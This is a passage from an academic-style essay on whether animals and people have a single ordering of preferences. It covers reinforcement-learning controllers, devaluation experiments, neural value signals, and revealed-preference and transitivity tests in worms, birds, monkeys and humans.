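V is the stored value of an action, r is the reward the action has just produced, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each time the animal takes the action, V changes by a(r − V), where r − V is the prediction error. Suppose a is 0.2, pressing a lever has a stored value of 10, and the food it delivers then becomes worthless. As soon as a planner has this information, its value for pressing drops from 10 to 0. The stored value changes only when the animal presses and gets the worthless food. It falls to 10 + 0.2(0 − 10) = 8 after one such press, to 6.4 after two, and is still about 1.1 after ten.

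The lag is longer when the reward comes at the end of a sequence. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), compare a planner to a search through a branching tree of possible futures, and a habit controller to a cache of stored answers. In their main example, a rat presses a lever and then enters a food tray to collect a pellet. Pressing alone delivers no food, so a cache updates the value of pressing from the stored value of entering the tray. With the same learning rate and no discount for delay, the values change as follows once the pellets are worthless.

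| Worthless pellets collected | Planner's value for pressing | Stored value of entering the tray | Stored value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.12 | 8.96 |

The first bad pellet has no effect on the value of pressing, because the rat pressed before it reached the tray.

The prediction error has a counterpart in the brain. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine cells in monkeys fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a cue regularly precedes the juice by about a second, the cells fire at the cue instead, and if the juice doesn't arrive, their firing drops at the moment it was due. Spurrett (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, endorses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's argument that this dopamine signal represents another representation, because it carries the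 information that an expectation of reward was too high or too low. If Shea is right, the brain must represent expected reward in some form, though it could do so separately for different controllers or different kinds of reward.

### When food loses its value

A planner and a cache can produce the same action for months, so experimenters have to change the value of a reward to tell them apart. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets (*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, 1981). They then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections at separate times.

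The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered anything, so they couldn't learn to stop pressing by getting bad pellets during the test. A cached value for pressing would therefore have been the same in both groups. The rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had learned separately about the food.

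Later experiments, which Daw and colleagues review, found that this depends on training. After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food. After extensive training with one action and one reward, they press about as much as if the food were still good. If they have two actions that lead to different rewards, they remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. There is also some evidence that over-trained rats enter the tray less often for a devalued food but press the lever as much as before, which would mean they work for food they are less willing to collect. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues show, however, the effect on tray entries was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups.

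Damaging or inactivating parts of the brain can distinguish the controllers more clearly, and the results are strong evidence against a single valuing process in rats. Rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, continue to respond to devaluation however long they train. Lesions in the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, make even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Inactivating another frontal area, the infralimbic cortex, makes over-trained rats sensitive again. Two rats that behaved identically before the food lost its value could therefore behave very differently afterwards, like the imagined mice that chose alike until a drug silenced a fear circuit.

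People also show the planner's pattern. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Valentin and colleagues in which people learned two actions that produced different foods, then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. Afterwards they chose the action for that food less often, even though neither action still delivered food. Activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, also fell for the action whose food had lost its value.

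It is less clear that the human brain keeps the two kinds of valuation separate. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, Daw, Dolan and colleagues used brain imaging to look for a signal in the ventral striatum that reflected only cached values, as earlier work had led them to expect. They found a mixture of cached and planned predictions, in roughly the proportions that best explained people's choices. This challenges the idea that people have a separate habit learner, at least in that region, and suggests that the two kinds of valuation are partly combined before the controllers compete.

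### Pigeons that peck away their food

Habits and plans eventually adjust to their consequences, but Pavlovian responses may not. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a key and then delivered grain regardless of what the pigeon did. Still, 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point during 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40.

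In 1969 Williams and Williams ran an experiment in which a lit key signalled grain, but a peck at the key cancelled the delivery. A pigeon could get all its food by leaving the key alone. The pigeons never stopped pecking completely, and they lost a considerable amount of food. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, only one bird collected more than 90% of the available rewards. The paper tests a computer model of the experiment that combines two learning systems. With settings that reproduce the behaviour of the other birds, simulated pigeons lose almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session and don't improve with time.

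The habit rule suggests why the pecking neither stops nor occurs on every trial. Let V now stand for the strength of the association between light and food, from 0 to 1, and suppose for simplicity that it equals the chance that the pigeon pecks on a given trial. Food then arrives on a fraction 1 − V of the trials, and the association stops changing on average when V = 1 − V, which gives V = 0.5. If the pigeon pecks more than that, food follows the light less often and the pecking weakens, and if it pecks less, food arrives more often and the pecking recovers. Real pigeons need not peck on exactly half the trials, but the calculation shows how a response can persist even though it always prevents food from arriving.

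These pigeons probably wanted food, but one of their controllers repeatedly made them peck a lit key, which lost them the food. If we read preferences directly from behaviour, the birds prefer pecking to eating, yet the light provokes pecking only because it predicts food. A utility function could still fit their choices by giving pecking a high value of its own, but it would hide the conflict between what the birds wanted and what the controller made them do.

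Some rats approach a lever or light that signals food, while others go straight to the place where the food will arrive. Redish, Schultheiss and Carter (2015), in *The Computational Complexity of Valuation and Motivational Forces in Decision-Making Processes*, attribute the first pattern to a Pavlovian controller and the second to habits or planning. The dopamine burst moves from the food to the signal in rats that approach the signal, as it did in Schultz's monkeys, but not in the others. Animals of the same species can therefore use different controllers for the same task.

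### Wanting and liking

Another division is between the processes that make an animal pursue a reward and those that register how good the reward is when it arrives. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls these wanting and liking. He measures liking in rats by their facial reactions, such as the tongue movements that follow a sweet taste. Rangel and colleagues report that drugs acting on opioid receptors in small parts of the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, two structures deep in the brain, increase these reactions. The rats later eat more of the food that came with the drug.

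In that experiment liking and consumption increased together. Better evidence that liking and motivation can separate comes from rats with almost no dopamine left in the striatum. Berridge and Terry Robinson found that these rats would not feed themselves but still made normal facial reactions when sugar solution reached their mouths. Apparently the rats could still enjoy food but lacked the motivation to pursue it. Schultz's recordings also make it hard to treat dopamine as a pleasure signal, since the dopamine cells stopped responding to juice that the monkeys expected.

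If wanting and liking can separate, pleasure is a poor candidate for the common currency of choice. Some pain researchers have proposed that pleasure and pain provide such a currency, but Spurrett points to mountaineers, who pursue an activity that is often very painful. An animal whose wanting and liking separate could still be a straightforward agent, because its choices could fit a stable ordering of what it wants. However, that ordering may be a bad guide to what the animal enjoys.

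### Different measurements, different rankings

An experimenter can measure how much an animal values something in three simple ways: offer it a choice, find out how much it will give up or how hard it will work, or see whether and how vigorously it approaches. Redish and colleagues argue that these methods can produce different rankings of the same options, and that each tends to engage a different controller. Choices engage planning, repeated work for a reward engages habits, and simple approach is often Pavlovian.

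Some of the evidence that one brain contains several valuation processes comes from research on addiction. Animals that will work for a drug take less of it when they can have another reward instead, even if both take little work to get. How hard an animal will work for each reward may also not match which one it chooses. To use invented numbers, a rat might press a lever up to 50 times for a dose of a drug and only 30 times for a sweet drink, but choose the drink when either is available for one press.

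Redish and colleagues suggest that having several valuation processes could explain why contingency management works. In this treatment, a clinic rewards drug users who test negative for drugs. When drug prices rise, drug use usually falls too little for the reward to work simply as an extra cost of taking drugs. They propose that offering an alternative reward leads people to deliberate, and predict that the reward will work better if it is easy to imagine. They also predict that people can relapse without craving, because a habit can restart drug use without any thought of the drug's effects.

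Not all of these mismatches require several controllers. An animal's needs change as it earns rewards. After 20 sips of a sweet drink, another sip may be worth very little, while another dose of a drug may still be worth a lot. A stable ordering of preferences could therefore produce both the animal's work and its choice. Redish and colleagues also acknowledge that any of the three controllers can solve a simple task in which an animal works for a reward, so measuring performance on that task doesn't identify the controller. The over-trained rats provide clearer evidence of conflicting valuations, since the experimenters changed only the value of the food.

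### The case for a common signal

If several controllers compute values differently, some part of the brain might still convert the results to one scale. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher defended a claim of this kind in *The root of all value* (2012). They reviewed 13 brain-imaging studies of people choosing or receiving rewards, including money, food, drink, reputation, relief from pain and pictures of attractive faces. Across these studies, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex rose with the strength of people's preferences. When Levy and Glimcher marked each study's most active spot on a single brain template, the spots were close together.

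Finding money and food signals in one brain region isn't enough to establish a common currency, because the region could represent them on separate scales. Levy and Glimcher therefore also required that activity be equal whenever a person finds two different rewards equally desirable. Only two of the studies met this stricter test, one comparing money with time spent looking at attractive faces and the other comparing money with food. Spurrett calls the overall agreement impressive but notes that all the experiments used money as one of the rewards. People have a lifetime of practice pricing things, so a choice between two rewards that aren't money would be more informative. He would also like tests of values that people refuse to trade at any price.

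Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They calculated an exchange rate from the amounts at which a monkey chose each juice equally often. If one drop of juice A was worth three drops of B, for example, some cells responded alike when the monkey chose one drop of A and when it chose three of B. Other cells tracked the value of a particular juice on offer. These responses didn't depend on where the juice's symbol appeared on the screen or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose. In 2008 they reported that a cell's response to one juice stayed the same when they offered a different juice alongside it. These findings are close to what we would expect from a proximal currency, at least for juice.

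### Whether the signal is value

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but deny that it normally chooses this way. They use "value" to mean a number that measures what an option is worth on its own, on a single scale for all types of goods. They propose that the brain instead learns what to choose, and that researchers have mistaken by-products of this learning for values.

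Hayden and Niv also object that many cells respond to an option differently depending on what else is available. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, cells fired weakly for reward B when the alternative was the better reward A, but strongly when it was the worse reward C. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found steadier responses, but say that most findings show responses changing with the alternatives. The cells might be adjusting their limited range of firing to the values on offer, as cells in the retina adjust to the light. Hayden and Niv prefer the simpler explanation that the firing reflects the result of a comparison. If so, it comes too late to be what the brain compares.

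They also suspect that some apparent value cells encode which option is present rather than its value. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some cells fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. Suppose a cell fires at a different rate for each of three rewards, and the rates are unrelated to value. Of the six possible orders of those rates, one matches the ranking by value and one reverses it, so on average a third of such cells would look like value cells. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's design is less open to this objection than most, because they varied the amount of each juice as well as the type.

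In one experiment, monkeys saw images that promised 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, and a computer could tell from their brain activity which amount was on offer. The computer might only have learned to tell the offers apart, so Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the activity represents value, two images that each promise 0.05 millilitres should together produce the same pattern as one image that promises 0.10, even if the monkey has never seen the pair before. They knew of nobody who had run this test. Shizgal and Conover's rats made choices that reflected the sum of the rewards, but this is not evidence that any group of cells does the addition.

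A further argument relies on experiments in which directing people's attention to a food changes their preference for it. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex also changes, although in Hayden and Niv's view the food is worth no more than before. This argument is less convincing, because an economist who infers value from choice would say that the food's value to the person had gone up. Hayden and Niv recognise this difficulty, which arises because nobody can measure subjective value independently of preferences.

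Their positive proposal comes from computer science. A program can learn a policy, a set of tendencies to act, without storing a value for each action. In a design called actor-critic, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than expected. If four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always picks one of the best actions, but you can't tell from these tendencies that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. This design lacks values for the individual options, but it is compatible with Shea's argument because the critic does represent expected reward.

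Hayden and Niv support this with an experiment in which people learned to choose between two options that sometimes gave rewards and, separately, between two that sometimes gave punishments. When the experimenters then offered the less rewarding option against the less punishing one, people tended to choose the less punishing one, even though it sometimes gave punishments and the other sometimes gave rewards. A policy learner, which learns which options to pick without storing their values, would do the same, because it had learned to pick the less punishing option and avoid the less rewarding one. A brain that stored each option's value relative to the average of its pair would also make this choice. Both explanations count against a common currency, which should rank options correctly across pairs.

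The strongest reply to Hayden and Niv is that damaging or stimulating these regions changes choices. Rangel and colleagues cite evidence that people with damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex have trouble choosing consistently. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues reported that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex raised the apparent value of individual offers to monkeys, while stronger stimulation made the monkeys' choices more erratic. The region therefore does more than register decisions made elsewhere. These results don't show that its signals cover every kind of option, and stimulation that strengthened a learned preference might affect choices in the same way as stimulation that raised a value.

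### Competition among actions

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek questions the standard view that the brain first evaluates the options, then picks one, and only then plans a movement. On his account, the brain begins to prepare several possible movements at once, and they compete in the regions that will control the winning one. Information about needs, rewards and risks from many parts of the brain strengthens or weakens each option, and the decision is over when one has suppressed the rest.

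Cisek and John Kalaska tested this by showing monkeys two possible targets for a reach and only later telling them which was correct. During the wait, cells in the premotor cortex tuned to each direction were active at the same time. After the instruction, activity for the correct target grew and activity for the other faded. Because the experimenters chose the correct target, the study is better evidence of competition between movements than between values.

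Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's recordings are a problem for any version of this account in which choices are always between movements. Cells that respond to juice regardless of the movement needed to get it could help the monkey choose a juice before it chooses a movement. Rangel and colleagues list as an open question whether the brain chooses among outcomes, actions, or both. Cisek has argued for a consensus across several levels, which would allow both. But if hunger and fear each strengthen some movements and weaken others, their effects have to combine somewhere. This brings back a limited common scale in Spurrett's sense, in which a stronger or weaker signal in a motor circuit can represent value, and no single region would need to rank all the animal's options.

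### Whether an arbiter restores unity

An animal with several controllers might still have one ordering if something decided between them in the right way. Daw and colleagues propose an arbiter that relies on whichever controller is less uncertain. Early in training this is the planner, because each new experience immediately affects its estimates for the whole tree, while a cache updates its values only one step back at a time. With practice the cache becomes more reliable, but the planner still makes small errors at each step of its search, so the cache takes over for actions several steps away from the reward. In tasks with more actions, the animal has less experience of each one, so the planner keeps its advantage. Simulations of this arbiter reproduce the main results of the devaluation experiments.

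Others have suggested different grounds for arbitration. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* emphasises that planning takes time. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide*, connect the problem to self-control, which they describe as a competition between default responses that use few resources and decisions that use more. Redish and colleagues propose that a controller may gain influence when the cells that represent its valuation agree with one another.

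These arbiters rank controllers by accuracy or speed; they don't rank food against safety, or pressing against resting. When training changes which controller controls behavior, the animal's ordering of actions can change too. Two rats may be equally hungry and equally averse to a pellet, but the moderately trained one stops pressing for it while the over-trained one continues.

The arbiter can even rank actions in an order that neither controller does. In Daw and colleagues' model, it takes each action's value from whichever controller is less uncertain about that action. Suppose the planner estimates a 0.3 chance of reward from pressing a lever and 0.5 from pulling a chain, while the cache holds 0.7 and 0.9. Both rank the chain higher. If the cache is more certain about the lever and the planner is more certain about the chain, the arbiter compares 0.7 for the lever with 0.5 for the chain,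 and the rat will probably press the lever.

An arbiter that compared each controller's highest-valued option on one scale would better restore unity, and Redish and colleagues say that most theories assume something like this. They reject the idea because they would expect such a scale to give the same ranking however an experimenter measured it. Their objection is only as strong as the evidence for incompatible rankings, and a stable ordering could explain some of that evidence. They consider how several controllers produce one animal's action to be among the most important open questions about decision-making.

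A defender of straightforward agency can argue that the controllers differ only in their factual estimates. In Daw and colleagues' model, the planner and the cache both estimate the chance of a valued reward, and Daw and colleagues stress that both serve the same rational ends. On this interpretation, the over-trained rat has an out-of-date estimate of what pressing will bring rather than a second set of preferences. It fails the condition of having one valuing process but may still have one ordering of outcomes, which it follows imperfectly. The interpretation is plausible for habits, because a few bad pellets would correct the estimate. It is much harder to apply to Williams and Williams's pigeons, which kept pecking although every peck gave them fresh evidence that pecking lost them food.

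## Testing animals and people for a single ordering

Williams and Williams's pigeons are puzzling partly because natural selection should work against behaviour that loses an animal so much food. An inherited way of choosing becomes more common if animals that use it leave more descendants than those that don't. Over many generations, animals should come to choose roughly as if they ranked their options by fitness, whichever controllers they use. This is the main biological reason to expect an animal to have one ordering. Researchers have tested for such an ordering by checking whether an animal's choices contradict each other, and have run similar tests on people.

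### Fitness as a currency

McNamara and Houston (1986) explain how a meal and a predator could be valued in the same currency: the number of offspring an animal can expect from then on. An action affects this number by changing the animal's chance of surviving and its condition if it does survive. The value of a meal or a danger is the amount by which it raises or lowers the expected number.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small bird has one chance to feed before a winter night, and that feeding carries a 10% risk of being caught by a hawk. If it survives until morning, it can expect four offspring. A thin bird has a 50% chance of surviving the night without feeding and a 90% chance if it has fed. Hiding gives it 0.5 × 4 = 2 expected offspring, while feeding gives it 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24, so it should feed. A fat bird has a 90% chance without feeding and a 95% chance if it has fed.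 Hiding gives it 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 expected offspring, while feeding gives it 0.9 × 0.95 × 4 = 3.42, so it should hide. A single currency, expected offspring, therefore accounts for both birds' opposite choices.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* notes that foraging theory often uses the rate of energy gain as a stand-in for fitness. One of the theory's best-known results, due to Eric Charnov, concerns when an animal should leave a patch of food. Suppose a bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 7, 4 and 2, and the next bush is two minutes away. An animal that stays one minute at each bush gets 10 berries every three minutes, or about 3.3 a minute. Staying two minutes gives it 4.25 a minute and staying three gives it 4.2, so it should leave after two.

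An animal can leave a patch at close to the best time without calculating any rates. In models of parasitoids, insects that lay their eggs in other insects, the insect's tendency to stay in a patch fades with time, and each host it finds raises or lowers that tendency. Louapre, van Alphen and Pierre (*Humans and Insects Decide in Similar Ways*, 2010) found that people deciding when to leave a patch use a motivational mechanism similar to that of parasitoids and bumblebees. So when a forager's timing fits the theory, that is evidence of an ultimate currency but not of a proximal one.

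Explaining clutch size is another success. In the 1940s David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young. Many birds lay somewhat fewer, and biologists explained much of the difference by taking into account that raising a large brood reduces the parents' later breeding.

In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017), Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues let male fruit flies choose between females from different inbred lines. The males' choices sorted the lines into a single ranking without cycles, and the males produced more offspring by following it.

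Each of these successes concerns one kind of decision. A bird that is good at deciding when to leave a bush and lays the right number of eggs might still be bad at deciding when to stop feeding and look for a mate. Energy gain can't stand in for fitness here because it leaves out mates and predators, and measuring the effect on lifetime reproduction would mean following animals until they died. It is therefore still largely an assumption that animals trade off food, mating and safety over a lifetime as if maximising fitness. Selection also favours only the better of the existing variants in the conditions in which they live, and pigeons did not evolve in conditions where pecking a key cancels food.

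### Three meanings of "rational"

The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings of rational behaviour. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that the behaviour results from good reasoning. Economists mean that the choices are consistent, so that some utility function fits them. Biologists mean that the behaviour maximises inclusive fitness, which counts effects on the reproduction of relatives as well as the organism's own.

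None of the economic, biological and psychological senses of rationality requires either of the others. A person can reason carefully about each of three decisions and still end up with cyclic preferences. An animal that always preferred the less nutritious of two foods would be consistent but bad at surviving. Among the three conditions for a straightforward agent, economic rationality is the condition that the agent has one stable ordering. Biological rationality adds a claim about what the ordering tracks, and the psychologists' sense concerns the process behind the choices.

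### The budget test

Economists have a strict test of whether choices are consistent, which they can use without a theory of what the chooser wants. They offer two goods at various prices and record what the chooser takes. For example, a chooser might have a budget of 10 to spend on two foods, where (2, 4) means 2 units of the first food and 4 of the second.

| Prices of the two foods | Bundle taken | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other bundle |
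|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (2, 4) | 2 + 8 = 10 | (4, 2) costs 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 2 and 1 | (4, 2) | 8 + 2 = 10 | (2, 4) costs 4 + 4 = 8 |

At the first prices, the chooser could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left to spend on more food. If it prefers more food to less, its choice shows that it prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2). Its choice at the second prices shows the reverse, so no utility function in which more is better can fit both choices.

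Contradictions can also arise across a chain of choices, as in the cycles that lead to money pumps. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out both kinds of contradiction. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of choices satisfies GARP, some utility function fits them all.

Few people satisfy the axiom perfectly, so Afriat also devised a score for how badly a chooser violates it. We shrink every budget to a fraction e of its size and treat a choice as showing a strict preference only over bundles that cost less than the shrunken budget. In the example, e = 0.8 reduces each budget from 10 to 8. The rejected bundles cost exactly 8, which is no longer less than the budget, so the contradiction disappears. Any larger fraction would leave the contradiction in place, so the chooser's efficiency score is 0.8. A chooser with no contradictions scores 1.

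Passing the test is weak evidence of a single ordering if the choices had little chance of conflicting. The chooser would have passed by taking (6, 2) at the first prices and (2, 6) at the second, because each time the other bundle would have cost 14, which was more than its budget. A good test therefore uses many overlapping budgets, and the results include how often a random chooser would pass.

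### Worms, monkeys and people

The simplest animal to have taken the budget test is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a microscopic worm with 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) held each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of bacteria, with its head free to swing between them. Worms grow faster on the bacteria in one of the streams. A worm eats by pumping its throat, and the experimenters counted the pumps from electrical recordings for 12 minutes. They treated pumps as money. Halving a stream's density doubles the price of its bacteria, because a worm needs twice as many pumps to swallow the same number.

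The worms generally favoured the better food, but they used most of their pumps on the worse one when the better one was dilute enough. Across seven combinations of food concentrations, their average choices contained no contradictions, whether or not the worms had previous experience of both foods.

This result has two weaknesses. The more serious, which Katzen and colleagues acknowledge, is that a chooser picking at random would have passed their seven-budget test 87% of the time. So they fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict what worms would choose on a standard set of 11 budgets, which a random chooser passes only 6% of the time. The predicted choices passed at least 98% of the time, but these are predictions, not observed choices. The other weakness is that each worm faced only one pair of prices, so no single worm could contradict itself, and the consistent choices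 are averages over groups of 6 to 28 worms.

Katzen and colleagues also prove that a simple rule guarantees success with two foods: the chooser never spends a smaller share of its effort on a food when that food becomes relatively easier to get. The chooser in the worked example broke this rule by spending 2 of its 10 on the first food when that food was relatively easy to get, and 8 when it was relatively hard to get. A worm can follow the rule by bending its head further towards whichever side smells better, without assigning a value to either food. Recordings from AWC, one of the sensory neurons that guide worms to food, are compatible with this. AWC responded when the better food gave way to the worse, but its activity matched neither the utility of the mixtures that worms chose nor any other measure of value the researchers tried. Eleven other pairs of neurons also respond to food, so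 the worm may represent value elsewhere.

It is also unclear what the worms were maximising. To maximise growth, they should have fed entirely from the denser stream, because the two foods differ too little in quality to offset the difference in density. Instead they ate a mixture. Katzen and colleagues conclude that the worms were probably not maximising fitness, at least as far as food is concerned, although a mixed diet might have benefits that nobody has measured. The worms may therefore be rational in the economists' sense but not in the biologists'.

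Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, tested individual animals much more thoroughly. Two rhesus monkeys chose between pairs of drinks, such as some blackcurrant juice with some grape juice. The experimenters adjusted the amount of one juice until a monkey chose each pair equally often. Over several months they collected 921 such points and joined them into indifference curves, along which every pair is equally attractive. One monkey would give up about 0.2 millilitres of blackcurrant juice to gain 0.1 millilitres of grape.

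If two indifference curves cross, the preferences are contradictory, because the pair at the crossing would be equal in value to two other pairs, one of which is better than the other. None of the monkeys' curves for the same two drinks crossed. The most demanding test of transitivity used 106 sets of choices, and violations averaged between 0.4% and 8.5% of trials. Consistency scores modelled on Afriat's index ranged from 0.83 to 1. Adding a third pair of drinks didn't change the monkeys' favourite.

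The monkeys chose the option they preferred more often than the alternative, but not every time. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues define preference by that frequency, so a monkey can have a perfectly transitive ordering and still make many individual choices that go against it. The requirement that an agent's choices fit one ordering has to be relaxed to allow for such choices, or no animal would meet it.

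With people, researchers can use money and test large samples. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each. In each decision, the person divided points between two accounts by picking a spot on a line whose slope set the relative prices. A random draw, with equal chances, then decided which account would pay out. The average efficiency score was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. Older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger people on average, and people with low incomes 3.3 points lower than people with high incomes. Among households with similar incomes and education, those where the person managing the money scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the score measures something that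 matters outside the experiment.

A person can score highly without choosing sensibly. Twenty-nine people put nearly all their points in the same account every time. Always choosing this way earns a perfect score, even though it often means buying the more expensive of two equally likely prizes. Choi and colleagues therefore paired each decision with its mirror image. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay, a person should regard (2, 4) and (4, 2) as equally good. Someone who takes (2, 4) at prices of 1 and 2 should then take (4, 2) at prices of 2 and 1, and these are the contradictory choices in the worked example. So a single decision to buy more of the more expensive account counts as a contradiction. By this stricter standard, the average score fell to 0.733.

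### Cycles and decoys

Other experiments have found animals whose choices do not fit a single ordering. In 1994 Sharoni Shafir reported that some honeybees had intransitive preferences among artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of nectar they held. In 2001 Thomas Waite let grey jays choose between raisins at different distances inside wire tubes, where a bird presumably feels less safe the further it goes in. The jays preferred one raisin at 28 centimetres to two at 42 centimetres, and two at 42 to three at 56, but they did not prefer the one raisin to the three.

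A jay could produce a full cycle by taking the nearer pile unless the further one has at least two more raisins. It would choose one raisin over two and two over three, because each difference is a single raisin, but it would choose three over one. The sugar in Gustafsson's coffee example works the same way. Kenneth May found cycles among college students who compared imaginary marriage partners on several qualities.

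Even *C. elegans* has cyclic preferences in some circumstances. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred the odour trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but preferred diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The paper rules out the possibility that the cycle came from pooling worms with different transitive rankings. However, the researchers had searched for doses that produced the cycle, so the result doesn't show how common such cycles are. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* reports that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce in human and animal data. It suggests that they can arise when a test mixes different motivations, as we would expect if separate valuation processes decided different comparisons.

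Other violations involve a decoy, an inferior option that changes the choice between two better ones. Suppose a hummingbird can visit flower A, with 10 microlitres of 40% sugar solution, or flower B, with 20 microlitres of 20% solution. The decoy, flower D, has 15 microlitres of 10% solution. B is sweeter than D and holds more, while A is sweeter than D but holds less. If the bird compares the flowers in pairs on each feature and counts the wins, A and B have one win each when they are the only flowers. Adding D gives A one more win, for sweetness, and B two more, so B leads by three wins to two although neither A nor B has changed.

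Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly found that wild rufous hummingbirds changed their preference between two artificial flowers when a third was present. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) found a similar effect in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with no neurons. They offered it foods that varied in richness and in exposure to light, which harms it. The slime mould passed one test of consistency, because its preferences were transitive, but failed another, because its preference between two equally attractive foods changed when a poorer one was available.

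Some decoy effects don't count against a stable ordering. If an animal chooses A and B half the time each, and then chooses A 45% of the time, B 35% and D 20% once D is added, the ratio of A to B has changed. But D may have replaced B on some occasions because the two are similar. A rise in B's share, say from 50% to 60%, does rule out a single stable ordering, and also any random mixture of orderings that are unaffected by the menu. If an animal's ordering varied randomly from trial to trial and it always picked its current favourite, adding D could never make it choose B more often, because whenever B is its favourite of the three options, B is also its favourite of the original two.

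### When inconsistency pays

Biologists have challenged many of these findings by pointing out that an option's value depends on the animal's state, as with the meal offered to the thin bird and the fat bird. An experimenter can tell a person about a new option, but an animal usually has to learn about it by trying it. If the decoy is a poor source of food, animals that have sampled it may be hungrier at the test than animals that have not, and hunger can change their choice between the other two options. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports experiments in which European starlings showed decoy effects when the groups differed in hunger, but not when the experimenters removed that difference.

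Experiments with monkeys confirm that an animal's state affects what it chooses. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found that monkeys gave up less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice if they had drunk 100 to 175 millilitres of grape juice before the session. Yamada, Tymula and colleagues (2013), in *Thirst-dependent risk preferences in monkeys identify a primitive form of wealth*, found that thirsty monkeys were more averse to risk. State can also affect how consistent the choices are. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose more consistently when hungry, and that one monkey, Ada, had several cycles in her preferences among foods when she was full. One plausible reason is that a full monkey has little to lose by choosing carelessly.

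Defenders of a single ordering can explain some violations as changes in the animal's state. But if they assume such a change whenever an animal's choices are inconsistent, no behaviour could count against their view. The starling experiments are persuasive because the experimenters controlled the birds' state independently and could see the effect appear and disappear.

In 2014 McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston argued, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, that an animal maximising its rate of food intake can have intransitive preferences even when its state stays the same. This can happen because the options in front of it now may vanish or reappear, so they carry information about what it will be able to eat later.

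An animal sometimes finds three kinds of food:

- A gives 3 units of energy and takes 1 minute to eat.
- B gives 5 units and takes 2 minutes, or 2.5 units a minute.
- C gives 7 units and takes 3 minutes, or about 2.3 units a minute.

A and C are one-off finds that vanish if the animal doesn't take them immediately. B keeps reappearing for a long time wherever the animal has seen it. If no B is around, the animal has to search, which brings in 1 unit a minute on average.

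When A and B are both present, the animal should take A. A minute spent on A gives 3 units instead of 2.5, and B will still be there afterwards. When B and C are present, it should take B, because three minutes of eating B give 7.5 units and C gives 7. But when A and C are present, it should take C. C gives 7 units in three minutes, while A gives 3 and the two minutes of searching that follow add 2, for a total of 5. The animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and any other pattern would bring it less food.

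A money pump would not work on this animal in its natural surroundings, because its choices always follow a single ordering of total amounts of food. The cycle appears only if we describe its options as A, B and C and leave out what comes next. If an experimenter presented each pair once and then took everything away, the animal might show the same cycle and gain nothing from it. Its choices would then be inconsistent, because it would still be applying a rule that works in the wild, where B comes back.

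McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed that selection can favour intransitive choices, but not that it produced the intransitive choices of any particular bee or jay. To show that, a researcher would have to measure how often the relevant foods reappear where the animals live and predict the cycles from those figures. Their argument also doesn't imply that every inconsistency is harmless. It does mean that an observer can't infer from a cycle alone that an animal has no stable ordering, just as Katzen and colleagues couldn't infer from consistent choices that their worms were maximising fitness.
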